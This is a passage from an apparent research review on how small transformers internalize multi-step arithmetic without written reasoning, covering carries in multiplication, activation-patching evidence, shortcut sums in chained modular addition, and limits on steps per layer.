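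The digits already written offer a way to make the sum exact. The fraction .65 consists of the last two answer digits, c₁ = 6 and c₀ = 5, and this is no accident. Each carry equals the column total below it, minus the digit written there, divided by ten. Substituting this into each column in turn gives

ĉₖ = sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + … + s₀/10ᵏ − cₖ₋₁/10 − cₖ₋₂/100 − … − c₀/10ᵏ.

For column 2 this is 19.65 − 0.65 = 19, and for column 3 it is 49.965 − 0.965 = 49. The formula is a weighted sum of column sums and written digits, with no rounding, and attention heads are good at computing weighted sums. A two-layer network could form the products in its first layer, add everything up with the second layer's heads, and convert 19 into 9 in the last MLP block.

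This would fit where the probes find the column total, the attention to the positions of c₀ and c₁, and the practice of writing the lowest digit first. It is still a conjecture, and the network may combine its inputs in a less orderly way. A simple test would be to overwrite c₁ with a wrong digit and check whether c₂ becomes wrong as the formula predicts.

### Reading a mechanism from averages

Bai and colleagues inferred the tree from attention maps averaged over 1,000 problems, and they report no experiment that intervenes on it. Averaging can hide how a head behaves on individual problems. A head that attends only to a₂ in half of the problems and only to b₀ in the other half has the same average map as a head that splits its attention evenly between the two digits in every problem, but only the second head could combine them.

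Activation patching would test the tree. One could run the model on 8331 × 5015 and replace the first-layer hidden state at b₀ with the one from 8231 × 5015. The product stored there should change from 15 to 2 × 5 = 10, making the total of column 2 equal to 14 and changing c₂ from 9 to 4. If the output stayed the same, either the model doesn't use the state at that position or it keeps a copy of the product elsewhere.

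One could test whether a position stores a product or the digits themselves by swapping hidden states between problems whose digits differ but have the same product, such as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4. If the position stores only the product, c₂ should not change. A separator would be the best place to try this because it has no input digit that could interfere.

Removing attention heads is a cruder alternative. Qiu and colleagues (2026) switched off one head at a time in small networks that multiply by a single digit, and recorded the effect on separate parts of the task. Bai and colleagues did no similar test on the heads in their tree.

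They also examined only one internalized network. Training by gradual deletion can succeed or fail depending on the random seed, so it would be useful to know whether successful runs arrive at the same tree. No independent group appears to have retrained the model and checked. The closest thing to a replication is artefactory-uk's *multiplication-icot*, a notebook with an untrained network of the same size. Its author built the embeddings by hand so that one head attends to a₁ and b₀, another to a₀ and b₁, and so on. The notebook therefore illustrates how heads can pick out pairs of digits, but is not evidence that training produces such a pattern.

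### Is distance the real difficulty?

Bai and colleagues present the tree as a solution to long-range dependency, in which each output digit depends on inputs far away in the text. Wei (2026) disputes this diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the distances come from writing the numbers in a row and would vanish in a better layout.

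Wei uses binary numbers and a grid in which the cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where values for the same output digit meet, and that column passes carries to the neighbouring row. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits and then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Five other designs, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids.

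Wei's result is good evidence that multiplication doesn't inherently require long-range connections, but it is a less fair comparison with the two-layer transformer. The grid contains every partial product from the start, so Wei's network never has to form one, and how the internalized model does this remains unexplained. Training also supplied the correct next state of the grid at every step. To multiply n-bit numbers, the network applies its rule about n + 2 times and keeps all intermediate results in the grid. It therefore has both the supervision and the scratchpad that written steps provide.

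The two findings are more compatible than Wei's criticism suggests. The internalized transformer's first layer pairs digits and stores the pairs at known positions, in effect building part of Wei's grid from a row of text. The distance between the original digits then no longer matters, and the second layer has to find only a few positions.

Wei did not examine the internalized model itself. The closest follow-up that intervenes on hidden states is by Satariyan and colleagues, who used activation patching on their own network to find the positions where it holds its carries. They point out that patching locates a carry but does not show how the network computed it.

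## Learning carries without any written steps

In two experiments, networks learned four-digit multiplication without training on any written steps. Bai and colleagues gave their network the column totals as extra training targets, while Satariyan and colleagues only put spaces between the digits. Comparing the two experiments helps show what the written steps had supplied.

### Column totals as a second target

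Bai and colleagues kept the two-layer network that fails under direct training and attached a linear readout to two of its four second-layer attention heads. When the model predicts answer digit cᵢ, the readout on head h turns the head's output oₕ,ᵢ into a single number,

zₕ,ᵢ = wₕ · oₕ,ᵢ,

where the trained vector wₕ is the same at all eight answer positions. An extra loss pulls this number towards the column total ĉᵢ:

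L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σᵢ (zₕ,ᵢ − ĉᵢ)², L = L_LM + λ L_aux.

L_LM is the usual next-token loss, the sums run over the two heads and the eight digits, and λ, whose value Bai and colleagues do not give, weights the extra term. For 8331 × 5015, both readouts should produce 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4 in turn. With the extra term, the network reached 99% accuracy, compared with about 1% without it.

Bai and colleagues describe this as success without any chain-of-thought supervision. The text contains no steps, but the training still supplies an intermediate value, the total for each column. That total equals ten times the outgoing carry plus the answer digit, and the model already trains on the answer digit, so the only extra information is the carry. Eight carries per problem replaced 46 written tokens, and the network had to find the partial products on its own.

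The form of the target probably matters as well as its content. Column 3 has four partial products, and a readout that gets one of them right removes about a quarter of the variation in the column sum. A purely additive estimate already accounts for most of that variation. The squared error therefore falls a little with each improvement, whereas the loss on the digit c₃ hardly changes until all four products are correct.

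Bai and colleagues take this result as confirmation that direct training fails because the model never learns to use distant digits. But the extra loss both makes the model use those digits and gives it a target it can approach gradually, and either change could explain the success. Training the readouts to predict only whether each carry is odd or even could separate the two explanations, because this target depends on the same distant digits but offers little reward for partial progress.

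The network learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, as the failing network had. It then learned c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅.

The model trained with the extra loss has attention maps similar to those of the internalized model, including a similar tree of digit pairs in the first layer. Unlike in the internalized model, one second-layer head attends simultaneously to all the digits that the column total requires, from a₀ to aₖ and from b₀ to bₖ, when the model predicts cₖ. This may be a direct effect of the extra loss, if the head is one of the two with a readout. The head cannot collect finished products from the positions of the first factor, because the masking rule hides the second factor from those positions. But it attends to the digits needed for a rough, purely additive estimate of the column sum, and could supply this estimate while the tree supplies the correction. Bai and colleagues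 compared only attention patterns, so the two networks may differ more than the maps suggest.

### A space before every digit

Satariyan and colleagues supplied no intermediate values at all. They trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million problems and their answers, written with the highest digit first and padded with zeros. For example, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 becomes

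8 3 3 1 * 5 0 1 5 = 4 1 7 7 9 9 6 5,

where every space is a token of its own. Three runs with different random seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. A run in the compact format, without spaces, reached 1%, although it lasted 200,000 updates and the others only 100,000. One run is not much, but the difference is far larger than the spread between seeds, and Bai and colleagues' directly trained networks stalled at the same level. The spaced format is still a weaker aid than written steps, with which the network reached 100% in 13,000 updates.

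The improvement likely occurs because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. In the compact format, the position that holds the 4 of 41779965 must represent that 4 for later positions and also work out the next digit, 1. In the spaced format, the position before the 1 holds a space, so it has no digit to represent. Satariyan and colleagues call this position the digit's prediction slot and compare it to filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols that can give a model room for hidden computation.

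The spaces also nearly double the number of positions where the network can compute, and they may make it easier to line up the columns. Satariyan and colleagues suggest testing spaces in only the answer or only the factors, but have not done so. Bai and colleagues' failed network had a row of meaningless delimiters between the question and the answer, so a few spare positions are not enough, at least in that smaller network. Separate slots are not strictly necessary, since Shen and colleagues' model got most four-digit products right with zero padding alone. Their text also contained spaces, but only to make the tokenizer treat each digit as one token, so there were no empty positions between digits.

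The choice of training problems may have contributed. Satariyan and colleagues adjusted the mix so that every number of carries, from none to seven, was well represented. For two random numbers up to 9999, about six of the seven columns that can receive a carry do so on average, so problems with few carries are rare. A balanced mix therefore adds mainly easier problems, although Satariyan and colleagues say they balanced it because problems with many carries are rare under uniform sampling. Adding easier problems had already helped direct training in the work of Qiu and colleagues.

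Easy problems alone cannot have been enough, since the compact run apparently used the same mix and failed. But nobody has shown that the spaces work without easy problems. If the 2,000 test problems followed the same mix, accuracy on random problems would probably be lower than 89%.

### The carry as an angle

To find out what the slots contain, Satariyan and colleagues recorded the hidden states there after each of the six layers (blocks 0 to 5). They projected these onto the few directions in which the states varied most. The projected states at each slot formed a ring or part of one.

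The slot for column 3 is the clearest case. After block 3, the points lie around the ring in the order of the carry into that column. After block 5, this order is gone and the points group by output digit. The slot seems to hold the carry first and the finished digit later.

The carries in a set of problems determine how much of the ring it covers. Problems like 1021 × 1022, which has no carries, occupy a short arc, while problems like 5176 × 9739, which has a carry into all seven columns, fill nearly the whole ring. Satariyan and colleagues compare the ring to a dial. A group with many different carries uses more of the dial, so the encoding need not change between easy and hard problems. Even in hard problems, the slots of the lowest columns form only arcs, because few carry values are possible there.

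The points on the map of column 3 appear to follow the full size of the carry, which ranges from 0 to 30 in the data, so the slot may keep more information than c₃ requires. When the model writes the highest digit first, the digits above column 3 are already written, so carries of 4 and 14 lead to the same c₃. Those two carries could share an angle on a ring, which is a natural shape for finding a last digit. The method used to make the map can also bend an ordinary ordered sequence into a curve, so the order of the points is better evidence than their shape.

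### Swapping one carry for another

To test whether the model uses these states, Satariyan and colleagues moved them between problems. For column 3, they took target problems with an incoming carry of 10 and source problems with an incoming carry of 5. They paired each target with the source whose column sum was closest. Across the columns they tested, the sums matched exactly in 90% to 96% of cases.

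Suppose both column sums are 48. The target's digit is 8, because 48 + 10 = 58, and the source's digit is 3, because 48 + 5 = 53. The test replaces the target's hidden state at one position, after one block, with the source's, and succeeds if the model then writes 3.

Swaps after blocks 0 and 1 had a success rate of at most 0.11 at every position. At the column's own slot, the rate rose to 0.46 after block 2, 0.67 after block 3 and 0.84 after block 4, while all other positions stayed near zero. A swap after block 5 is uninformative, because by then the state at the slot alone determines the output.

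Matching the column sums was essential. In a similar test on column 4, replacing states with the average state of unmatched source problems succeeded in only about 10% of cases, compared with 85% to 95% for matched pairs.

Another test varied the difference between the two carries. If the source's carry is smaller by 3, for example, the digit should drop by 3, wrapping around below zero. In column 3, the digit shifted by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases for every difference tested. These rates are higher than 0.84, probably because the test measures the shift from the digit the model wrote before the swap, so the model's mistakes do not lower them. Columns 1, 2 and 7 behaved similarly, while columns 4 to 6 shifted only partly.

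These results show that the slot causally affects the digit, but not exactly what the slot holds. When the column sums are equal, a source with a different carry also has a different column total, and Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that a successful swap could have transferred either one. It could also have transferred the source's finished digit, since the test checks for that digit. The ring after block 3 is evidence for the carry at that stage, but swaps succeed most often one block later, nearer to the point where the slot settles on a digit.

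Because of the same ambiguity, an analysis of two-digit addition in the interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) probably mistook the answer's tens digit for a carry. Swaps between chosen pairs of problems seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers of a language model, but in those pairs the carry changed exactly when the tens digit did. The test failed completely with random pairs.

For multiplication, Satariyan and colleagues propose source-target pairs whose column sums end in different digits. Suppose the target's column sum is 48, and the source has a column sum of 41 and a carry of 5. Transferring only the carry gives 48 + 5 = 53, so the digit is 3. Transferring the source's column total, 41 + 5 = 46, gives the digit 6.

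### A detour through the neighbouring slot

In all three runs, the swap at a column's own slot reached its full effect by block 1 for columns 1 and 7, at the ends of the product, with success rates of 0.78 and 1.00. Column 1 receives its carry from a single product, and column 7 has no products of its own, so its digit is the incoming carry. In columns 2 to 6, the effect appeared only in later blocks.

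In columns 4 and 5, the carry seems to take an indirect route. For column 4, a swap at the column's own slot had no effect up to block 3. After blocks 2 and 3, a swap at column 5's slot affected column 4 instead, with success rates of 0.36 to 0.39. After block 4, a swap at column 4's own slot had a success rate of 0.15.

The neighbour would have this carry because the model writes c₅ before c₄. The digit c₅ depends on the carry out of column 4, which depends on the carry into column 4, so the model needs the carry into column 4 one digit early. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the model assembles this carry at the slot for column 5 and then passes it on.

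The numbers are too low to establish the whole route. A rate of 0.15 before the last block means most of the information needed for column 4 must either arrive during that block or be held in several places at once. Swapping both slots together would show how much the pair accounts for. Satariyan and colleagues have also not identified the attention heads that would carry out the transfer.

### Errors of exactly one

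Most remaining mistakes were in c₃ and c₄, and nearly all were off by one. Satariyan and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may estimate a carry one too high or too low, which shifts the digit by one. Or it may get the carry right but make a small error when it converts the result into a digit. Its input embeddings place the digits in numerical order around a circle, so a small error along the circle can produce a neighbouring digit.

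*The Shape of Addition* (2026) supports a version of the first explanation for large language models that add numbers. It proposes that these models hold the carry as a continuous quantity, computed from all the lower columns, and round it down later. A value of 1.51 becomes a carry of 1, while a value of 0.9 should round down to 0 but is at high risk of becoming a carry of 1 by mistake.

If this happens in the spaced network, errors should cluster in problems where the unrounded carry is close to a whole number, like the 4.9965 that the lower columns of 8331 × 5015 contribute to column 4. Satariyan and colleagues do not break down errors this way, and Bolton and colleagues found no similar pattern in other models' two-digit multiplication.

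### Which digit comes first

Bai and colleagues have the model write the lowest digit first, while Satariyan and colleagues have it write the highest first. With the lowest digit first, the digits already written contain the exact fraction that rounding has to remove. A model that writes the highest digit first does not have these digits yet, so it must round internally. This may be one reason the spaced network still makes off-by-one errors, though the two networks differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

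Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of digit order on an easier task, multiplying a number by a single digit. With four attention heads, their network got 90.1% of products right when it wrote the most significant digit first and 99.3% when it wrote the least significant digit first.

In addition experiments, digit order changed what a model computed in advance. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer networks to add three-digit numbers and probed the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the first answer digit. When a network read and wrote single digits with the lowest first, a linear probe for the second answer digit was 11% accurate, about chance. With the highest digit first, accuracy rose to 29%. When a network read each number as one token but still wrote single digits, accuracy was 12% with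 the lowest digit first and 69% with the highest first.

Baeumel and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what the loss rewards from what the task requires. At each position, the loss rewards only the next digit, but writing the hundreds digit of a sum correctly requires knowing whether the tens produce a carry. The network must therefore learn about the tens without direct feedback. Multiplication has this mismatch in both digit orders, because the full carry cannot be determined from the written digits even when the lowest digit comes first. Bai and colleagues' extra loss removes the mismatch by rewarding the carry itself.

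In theory, multiplication stays hard in both digit orders as the numbers grow. Baliga and Kim (2026), in *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, study transformers whose heads can each read only a fixed number of positions. They prove that such a model's accuracy on a middle digit approaches that of guessing, even if it receives all the earlier digits. Writing the whole product requires extra tokens in proportion to its length. This result does not conflict with success on four-digit numbers, because it concerns very long numbers and ordinary attention heads can read every position. It also does not address how easily training finds a solution.

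### How small networks carry in addition

Researchers understand carries in addition better, partly because a carry there is never more than 1. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer networks that process all positions at once, without the masking rule. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The second layer's attention heads determine which columns need a carry, and the last MLP block adds the carry. Small text-generating models worked the same way.

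Writing the highest digit first makes addition harder, because the model may have to work out a carry through many columns before it writes anything. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small networks on such problems with up to 15 digits. They enriched 60% of the training data with hard cases, including long chains of carries, because these chains are rare in random sums. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems.

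The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues derived from these networks gives each column one of three values. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less produces no carry, and one that reaches 10 or more produces a carry. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the tens and hundreds both add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units. The units add up to 13 and produce a carry, so the tens and then the hundreds do too, and the answer starts with 1.

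Quirke and colleagues have stronger causal evidence than either multiplication experiment provides. In four networks that they examined closely, they swapped internal states between problems that differed in the deciding carry, and only the answer digit that depended on this carry changed. Swaps between problems with the same deciding carry did not have this effect. When they varied the carry signal gradually, the output jumped from one digit to the next. In a five-digit network, they also kept only the 48 of 152 components that their map identified as useful and replaced the rest with average values. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead.

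Several attention heads supply the same carry, so removing any one of them has little effect. Quirke and colleagues could not show which head, if any, selects the column that determines the carry.

The three-valued scheme would not be enough for multiplication. A column sum of 48 produces a carry of 4 if the incoming carry is 0 or 1, 5 if it is between 2 and 11, and 6 if it is between 12 and 21. The outgoing carry depends on the incoming one in almost every column, so the model needs the size of the incoming carry to determine it.

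An intervention on a large model can suggest a carry that the model does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a carry in two-digit addition. They trained a linear map to find directions in the hidden states that could transfer a carry from one problem to another. For example, a transfer from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should make the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. They found two directions that controlled the answer in this way, but when they deleted both, the model still solved 98.8% of problems, compared with 99.1% before. The map had linked two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes problems with a carry from those without, and another that shifts the answer by ten.

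Deleting part of a model gives imperfect evidence too, because the model can sometimes compensate for the missing part. A failed intervention is no more conclusive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that swapping a supposed carry did not support a simple causal account, but cautions that the information may still be present.

The swaps in the spaced multiplication network are less vulnerable to this problem, because Satariyan and colleagues exchanged whole hidden states and did not search for directions that produced the desired result. But they did not test the network without the ring. One could remove the ring by giving every problem the same average angle while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the network relies on the ring, it should then get most middle digits wrong.

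## Chained arithmetic: intermediate results computed layer by layer

The partial products of 8331 × 5015 do not depend on one another, so a network can form them all at once. A chain of small sums looks different:

a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d.

Here, computing c requires d, and computing d requires a. If an internalized model ever repeats its written steps in order, from lower to higher layers, it should do so on problems like this.

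### Intermediate results at the last token

In 2024, Yijiong Yu published an early test on a Mistral 7B model that had undergone implicit CoT training. Yu used linear probes to look for the result of every step in the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Each result became readable in later layers than the one before. With five steps, the model reached its last layer before all the results had appeared.

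The probes detected little trace of the intermediate steps in Qwen2.5-72B, which had no such training and was only prompted to give the answer without steps. Yu concludes that prompted models may rely on experience, while trained ones calculate the steps. The contrast gives some support to this conclusion, but the two models also come from different families, and one is ten times the size of the other. Probing one model before and after internalization would be a cleaner test.

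Mistral solved 78.2% of three-step problems when the equations came in the order of calculation, but only 13.7% when they came in reverse. The masking rule makes the reversed order harder. In the forward order, the position at the end of "d = a + 5" has access to the value of a, so the network can compute d there. In the reversed order, "c = 1 + d" comes before the equation that defines d, and no position in it has access to that later equation. The network can therefore solve the equations only near the end of the prompt. Even so, such a large drop suggests that Mistral had learned a procedure specific to one order.

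### What a probe at one position can miss

A network can store an intermediate result at the equation that defines it without copying it to the end of the prompt, in which case probes at the last token would miss it. Not finding the middle steps in Qwen is therefore weaker evidence than finding them in Mistral.

Results also depend on the type of probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares several types on a model that solves word problems with written steps. A plain linear probe did poorly at reading the number the model was about to write, while a logistic probe and a small neural network both reached about 92% accuracy in the top layers. A probe designed for values arranged in a circle also did well. The logistic probe is also linear in the hidden state, but it scores each candidate number separately, whereas a plain linear probe has to place all the numbers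 along one scale.

Probes can also find a result that the model never computed. In the example, d = c − 1, so a linear probe can compute d itself from a state that contains c and the operand 1. This is unlikely to fully explain the Mistral findings, because the earlier results became readable before the later ones.

Finally, a model can merge steps. It can combine "d = a + 5" and "c = 1 + d" into "c = a + 6" before it has worked out a, so no hidden state needs to contain the value of d.

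### Results passed along a diagonal

Searching every position with interventions instead of probes avoids several of these problems. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, using a 12-layer GPT-2 that they trained from scratch. They were motivated partly by Yu's tests, in which a model of about 70 billion parameters solved only about half of the four-step problems without writing out the steps.

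The problems are chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, so every number, including the answer, is a single token. The network therefore has one forward pass to compute the answer, whereas a network trained on multiplication gets a new pass for each digit.

The training set contained every possible one-step problem and 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps, each with two sets of variable names. With only one set, the model failed on familiar templates when the names changed. The equations always appeared in the order of calculation. The data had no written steps at any stage, so the model was trained directly rather than through internalization.

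The network reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. Lin and colleagues had removed test problems whose earlier steps, apart from the first, repeated a training template, so the network could not simply recall intermediate results.

To trace the calculation, they changed one number in a problem, patched hidden states from the changed run into the original one, and measured the effect on the logit of the correct answer r:

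PE = (Logit_clean(r) − Logit_patched(r)) / Logit_clean(r).

Replacing states had the largest effects at the end of each equation, and these effects appeared in higher layers further along the text. The network thus appears to finish each step at the end of its equation and pass the result to the next equation in a slightly higher layer. The map of effects is somewhat coarse because replacing a single state had only a marginal effect, so Lin and colleagues replaced blocks of four states, covering two neighbouring tokens in two neighbouring layers. They averaged the results over 100 problems.

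A diagonal of effects doesn't show what the states contain. They might hold a running list of the operands, with all the arithmetic done at the end. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the first two steps in two ways.

| Problem | a | d |
|---|---|---|
| Original: a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Same result: a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Different result: a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4 | 5 | 9 |

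If the network passes on only the value of d, states copied from the second problem should stop having an effect after the second step, because d is still 15 there even though two of the original operands have changed. States copied from the third problem, where d changes, should continue to have an effect. The effect did shrink between the second and third steps when d stayed at 15, and it remained strong when d changed. This is good evidence that the states at that point hold the result and not just the operands used to compute it. Bai and colleagues report no comparable test for the partial products in their multiplication network.

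Another test limited how far back each token could attend. An equation such as "d = a + 5," takes six tokens, so with a window of six, its last token can attend only to its own equation. Accuracy collapsed completely at this setting. Earlier tokens in the equation could still attend to the previous one and pass information forward, but the trained network evidently did not use that route. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step, whereas a network that gathered all the operands at the end would have needed a window covering most of the problem.

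Patching the attention heads and MLP blocks separately showed that attention mattered most in the middle layers and the MLP blocks in the early and final ones. Lin and colleagues infer that attention carries the intermediate results to later layers, but they do not work out how the network performs each addition.

So a network can learn to compute steps in order without training on written steps, and finding ordered steps inside an internalized model does not prove that training on written ones produced them. Training on a mixture of lengths may have partly served the same purpose, much as easier problems helped guide training on multiplication. Huang and colleagues show that each layer of their internalized parity network handles one level of the written steps, but they designed the network with each level already assigned to a layer.

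### When adding up the numbers is enough

Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on equations in varying order. It still solved every two-step problem, but accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%, whether the test equations came forwards, backwards or shuffled. The failures were concentrated in problems that subtract a variable from a number.

Consider a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. Step by step, a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9. One can get the same answer without finding a or b, by adding up the numbers with the signs in front of them:

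6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9.

The order of the equations makes no difference to this sum. Now change the middle equation to b = 3 − a. Then b is −5, which is 18 modulo 23, and c is 22. The numbers with their visible signs give 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, and moving the minus sign to the 3 gives 9 again. The correct sum is

−6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23,

so subtracting a has reversed the signs of both numbers inside it.

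Lin and colleagues call the simple sum a shortcut. On problems that never subtract a variable, it is a valid parallel algorithm, because numbers can be added in any order. It becomes a faulty shortcut only when the network also applies it to problems where signs must change.

Patching supports this account. In a larger, pretrained GPT-2, only the number tokens and the output position affected the answer as long as no variable was subtracted. When a variable was subtracted, its position also mattered, which suggests that the network then tried to use its value. In contrast, the network trained on a fixed order had an accuracy on seven-step problems that varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables.

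The further results are less negative than the paper's title. The table gives accuracy on five-step problems with equations in random order. The first row follows from how Lin and colleagues generated their data, giving each step after the first a 25% chance of subtracting a variable.

| Subtracted variables | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of five-step problems | 32% | 42% | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
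| 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 Medium | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| The same, 50,000 templates per length | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| The same, 500,000 five-step templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Random guessing would score about 0.04. The network trained from scratch drops almost to that level once a problem has a single subtracted variable, as expected if it uses the shortcut. The others clearly do more than add up visible numbers, since that method could not score 0.95 on problems with two subtracted variables.

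Lin and colleagues argue that more data raises these scores without fixing the underlying flaw, since accuracy in the last column stays low. But problems in that column are rare. Only about 98 of 25,000 five-step templates would subtract a variable at every opportunity, and about 1,950 of 500,000. Accuracy on them rose from 0.08 to 0.44 as their number grew, so scarcity could explain much of the weakness. The better models may compute the variables one after another, or they may have learned to reverse signs in a parallel sum.

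General-purpose models from 2024 showed a similar pattern when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems without subtracted variables, but about 30% of those with two. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps was not its main difficulty.

### When only the last results remain

In Liang and Pan's CODI experiments, only the last one or two intermediate values could be read from the model on problems with four or more steps. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the model works through the steps in order. They searched every input position as well as the model's extra vectors, so their search did not have the main gap in Yu's.

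In Liang and Pan's network, long chains left no readable trace when no operation merged different values. Lin and colleagues' problems are also reversible, since adding or subtracting a number modulo 23 never merges two values. Yet their network carried its results through as many as seven steps, so reversibility alone doesn't prevent step-by-step computation. Liang and Pan's network had three layers and had to multiply, while Lin and colleagues' had twelve and only had to add and subtract. This fits Liang and Pan's broader conclusion that the breakdown depends on how hard the task is for a given model and amount of training, not only on the number of steps.

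Neither network went through stepwise internalization. For that method, the ordered results in Mistral remain the main evidence on chained arithmetic, and they come from probes without a causal test. One could repeat the fixed-d experiment on the internalized Mistral. If the model uses the results that the probes find, swapping in a state with the same d should leave the answer unchanged.

### How many steps fit into the layers

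If each step uses at least one layer, a model cannot answer a chain with more steps than it has layers. Some experiments are consistent with this limit. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style networks on questions that need two, three or four linked lookups. With the number of lookups, the layers required grew linearly and the training data required grew exponentially.

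But one step per layer isn't a hard limit for transformers in general. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives a much higher one for chains of symbolic links. With wide enough hidden states, the number of steps that L layers can cover in one pass lies between

2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2.

For three layers, the predicted range is three to four steps, and a trained three-layer network reached the maximum. For twelve layers, the range is 2,047 to 88,573 steps. The growth is exponential because the network can join neighbouring pieces of the chain before the starting value is available. For example, it can merge "d = a + 5" and "c = 1 + d" without the value of a. If one layer produces pieces two steps long, the next can join those into pieces four steps long. Merging needs enough room in the hidden states to hold many pieces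 at once.

How many steps a model can compute therefore depends on both its number of layers and the algorithm it has learned. Mistral ran out of layers at five steps because it computed the steps in order, and a model that merged steps would have had layers left over.

On their own, models learn to chain far fewer steps than is theoretically possible. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests planning on star-shaped graphs, where no local clue shows which branch leads to the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt, managed at most seven steps without writing. Fine-tuning made smaller models more robust, but they reached similar depths, and the paper concludes that scale alone does little to help. The architecture can support deeper searches than training found here. In the curriculum experiments of Huang, Nickell and colleagues, the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to search 256 moves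 ahead when the difficulty increased gradually.

Part of the difficulty may be that computing in sequence makes a network learn the same operation more than once. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation, and on questions that combine two of these facts. The network had formed the intermediate entity by layer 5, and the higher layers then looked up the second fact.

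This worked for new combinations only if the second fact had also been the second half of some training question. If that fact had appeared in training only by itself, the network's accuracy on the combination stayed near chance, although it could recall the fact perfectly when asked directly. For single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact from an intermediate entity.

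Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the network represented the intermediate entity correctly. They replaced the entity's hidden state at layer 5 with one from a different fact that ended in the same entity, and late in training the network usually still gave the correct answer. Training the upper layers to look up facts from hidden states greatly improved performance on the failing cases. So did a looped design in which the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so they can reuse what those layers learned.

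Arithmetic may require the same duplication. A network that adds in one layer and again three layers later must learn addition in both layers' weights. But Lin and colleagues' network handled chains two steps longer than any in its training, so some of its layers could presumably add at points in a chain where no training problem had required it. The drop from 99% at six steps to about 90% at seven may show where this ability begins to fail.

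### Similar final states

One can also compare the hidden states of an internalized model with those of a model that writes its steps, instead of looking for individual results. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in three ways on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One version learned only the answers, one learned to write its reasoning before the answer, and the third followed a schedule modelled on stepwise internalization. The questions concern three causal structures: a confounder (one cause of two events), a chain, and a collider (two causes of one event).

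For every question, Wang and colleagues took the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They compared these states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and by linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the matrices X and Y hold the states of two models, with one row per question and the mean of each column removed, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

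where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when both models arrange the questions in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

| Questions | Internalized and explicit CoT: cosine | CKA | Internalized and direct training: cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Chain | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
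| Collider | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Wang and colleagues take the high similarity as evidence that the model has internalized reasoning like that of the written steps. A simpler explanation is that the last layer's state at the end of the prompt determines the next token, which is "Yes" or "No" for a directly trained model but the start of a sentence of reasoning for a model with explicit CoT.

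The supposedly internalized model may be about to begin the same sentence. Its training stopped counting the written steps in the loss but left them in the text, so the model could always see them when it learned to predict the answer. Stepwise internalization, by contrast, deletes tokens from the text. Wang and colleagues also describe this model as generating reasoning steps before its final answer during evaluation. The similarity could therefore arise because both models still reason in writing.

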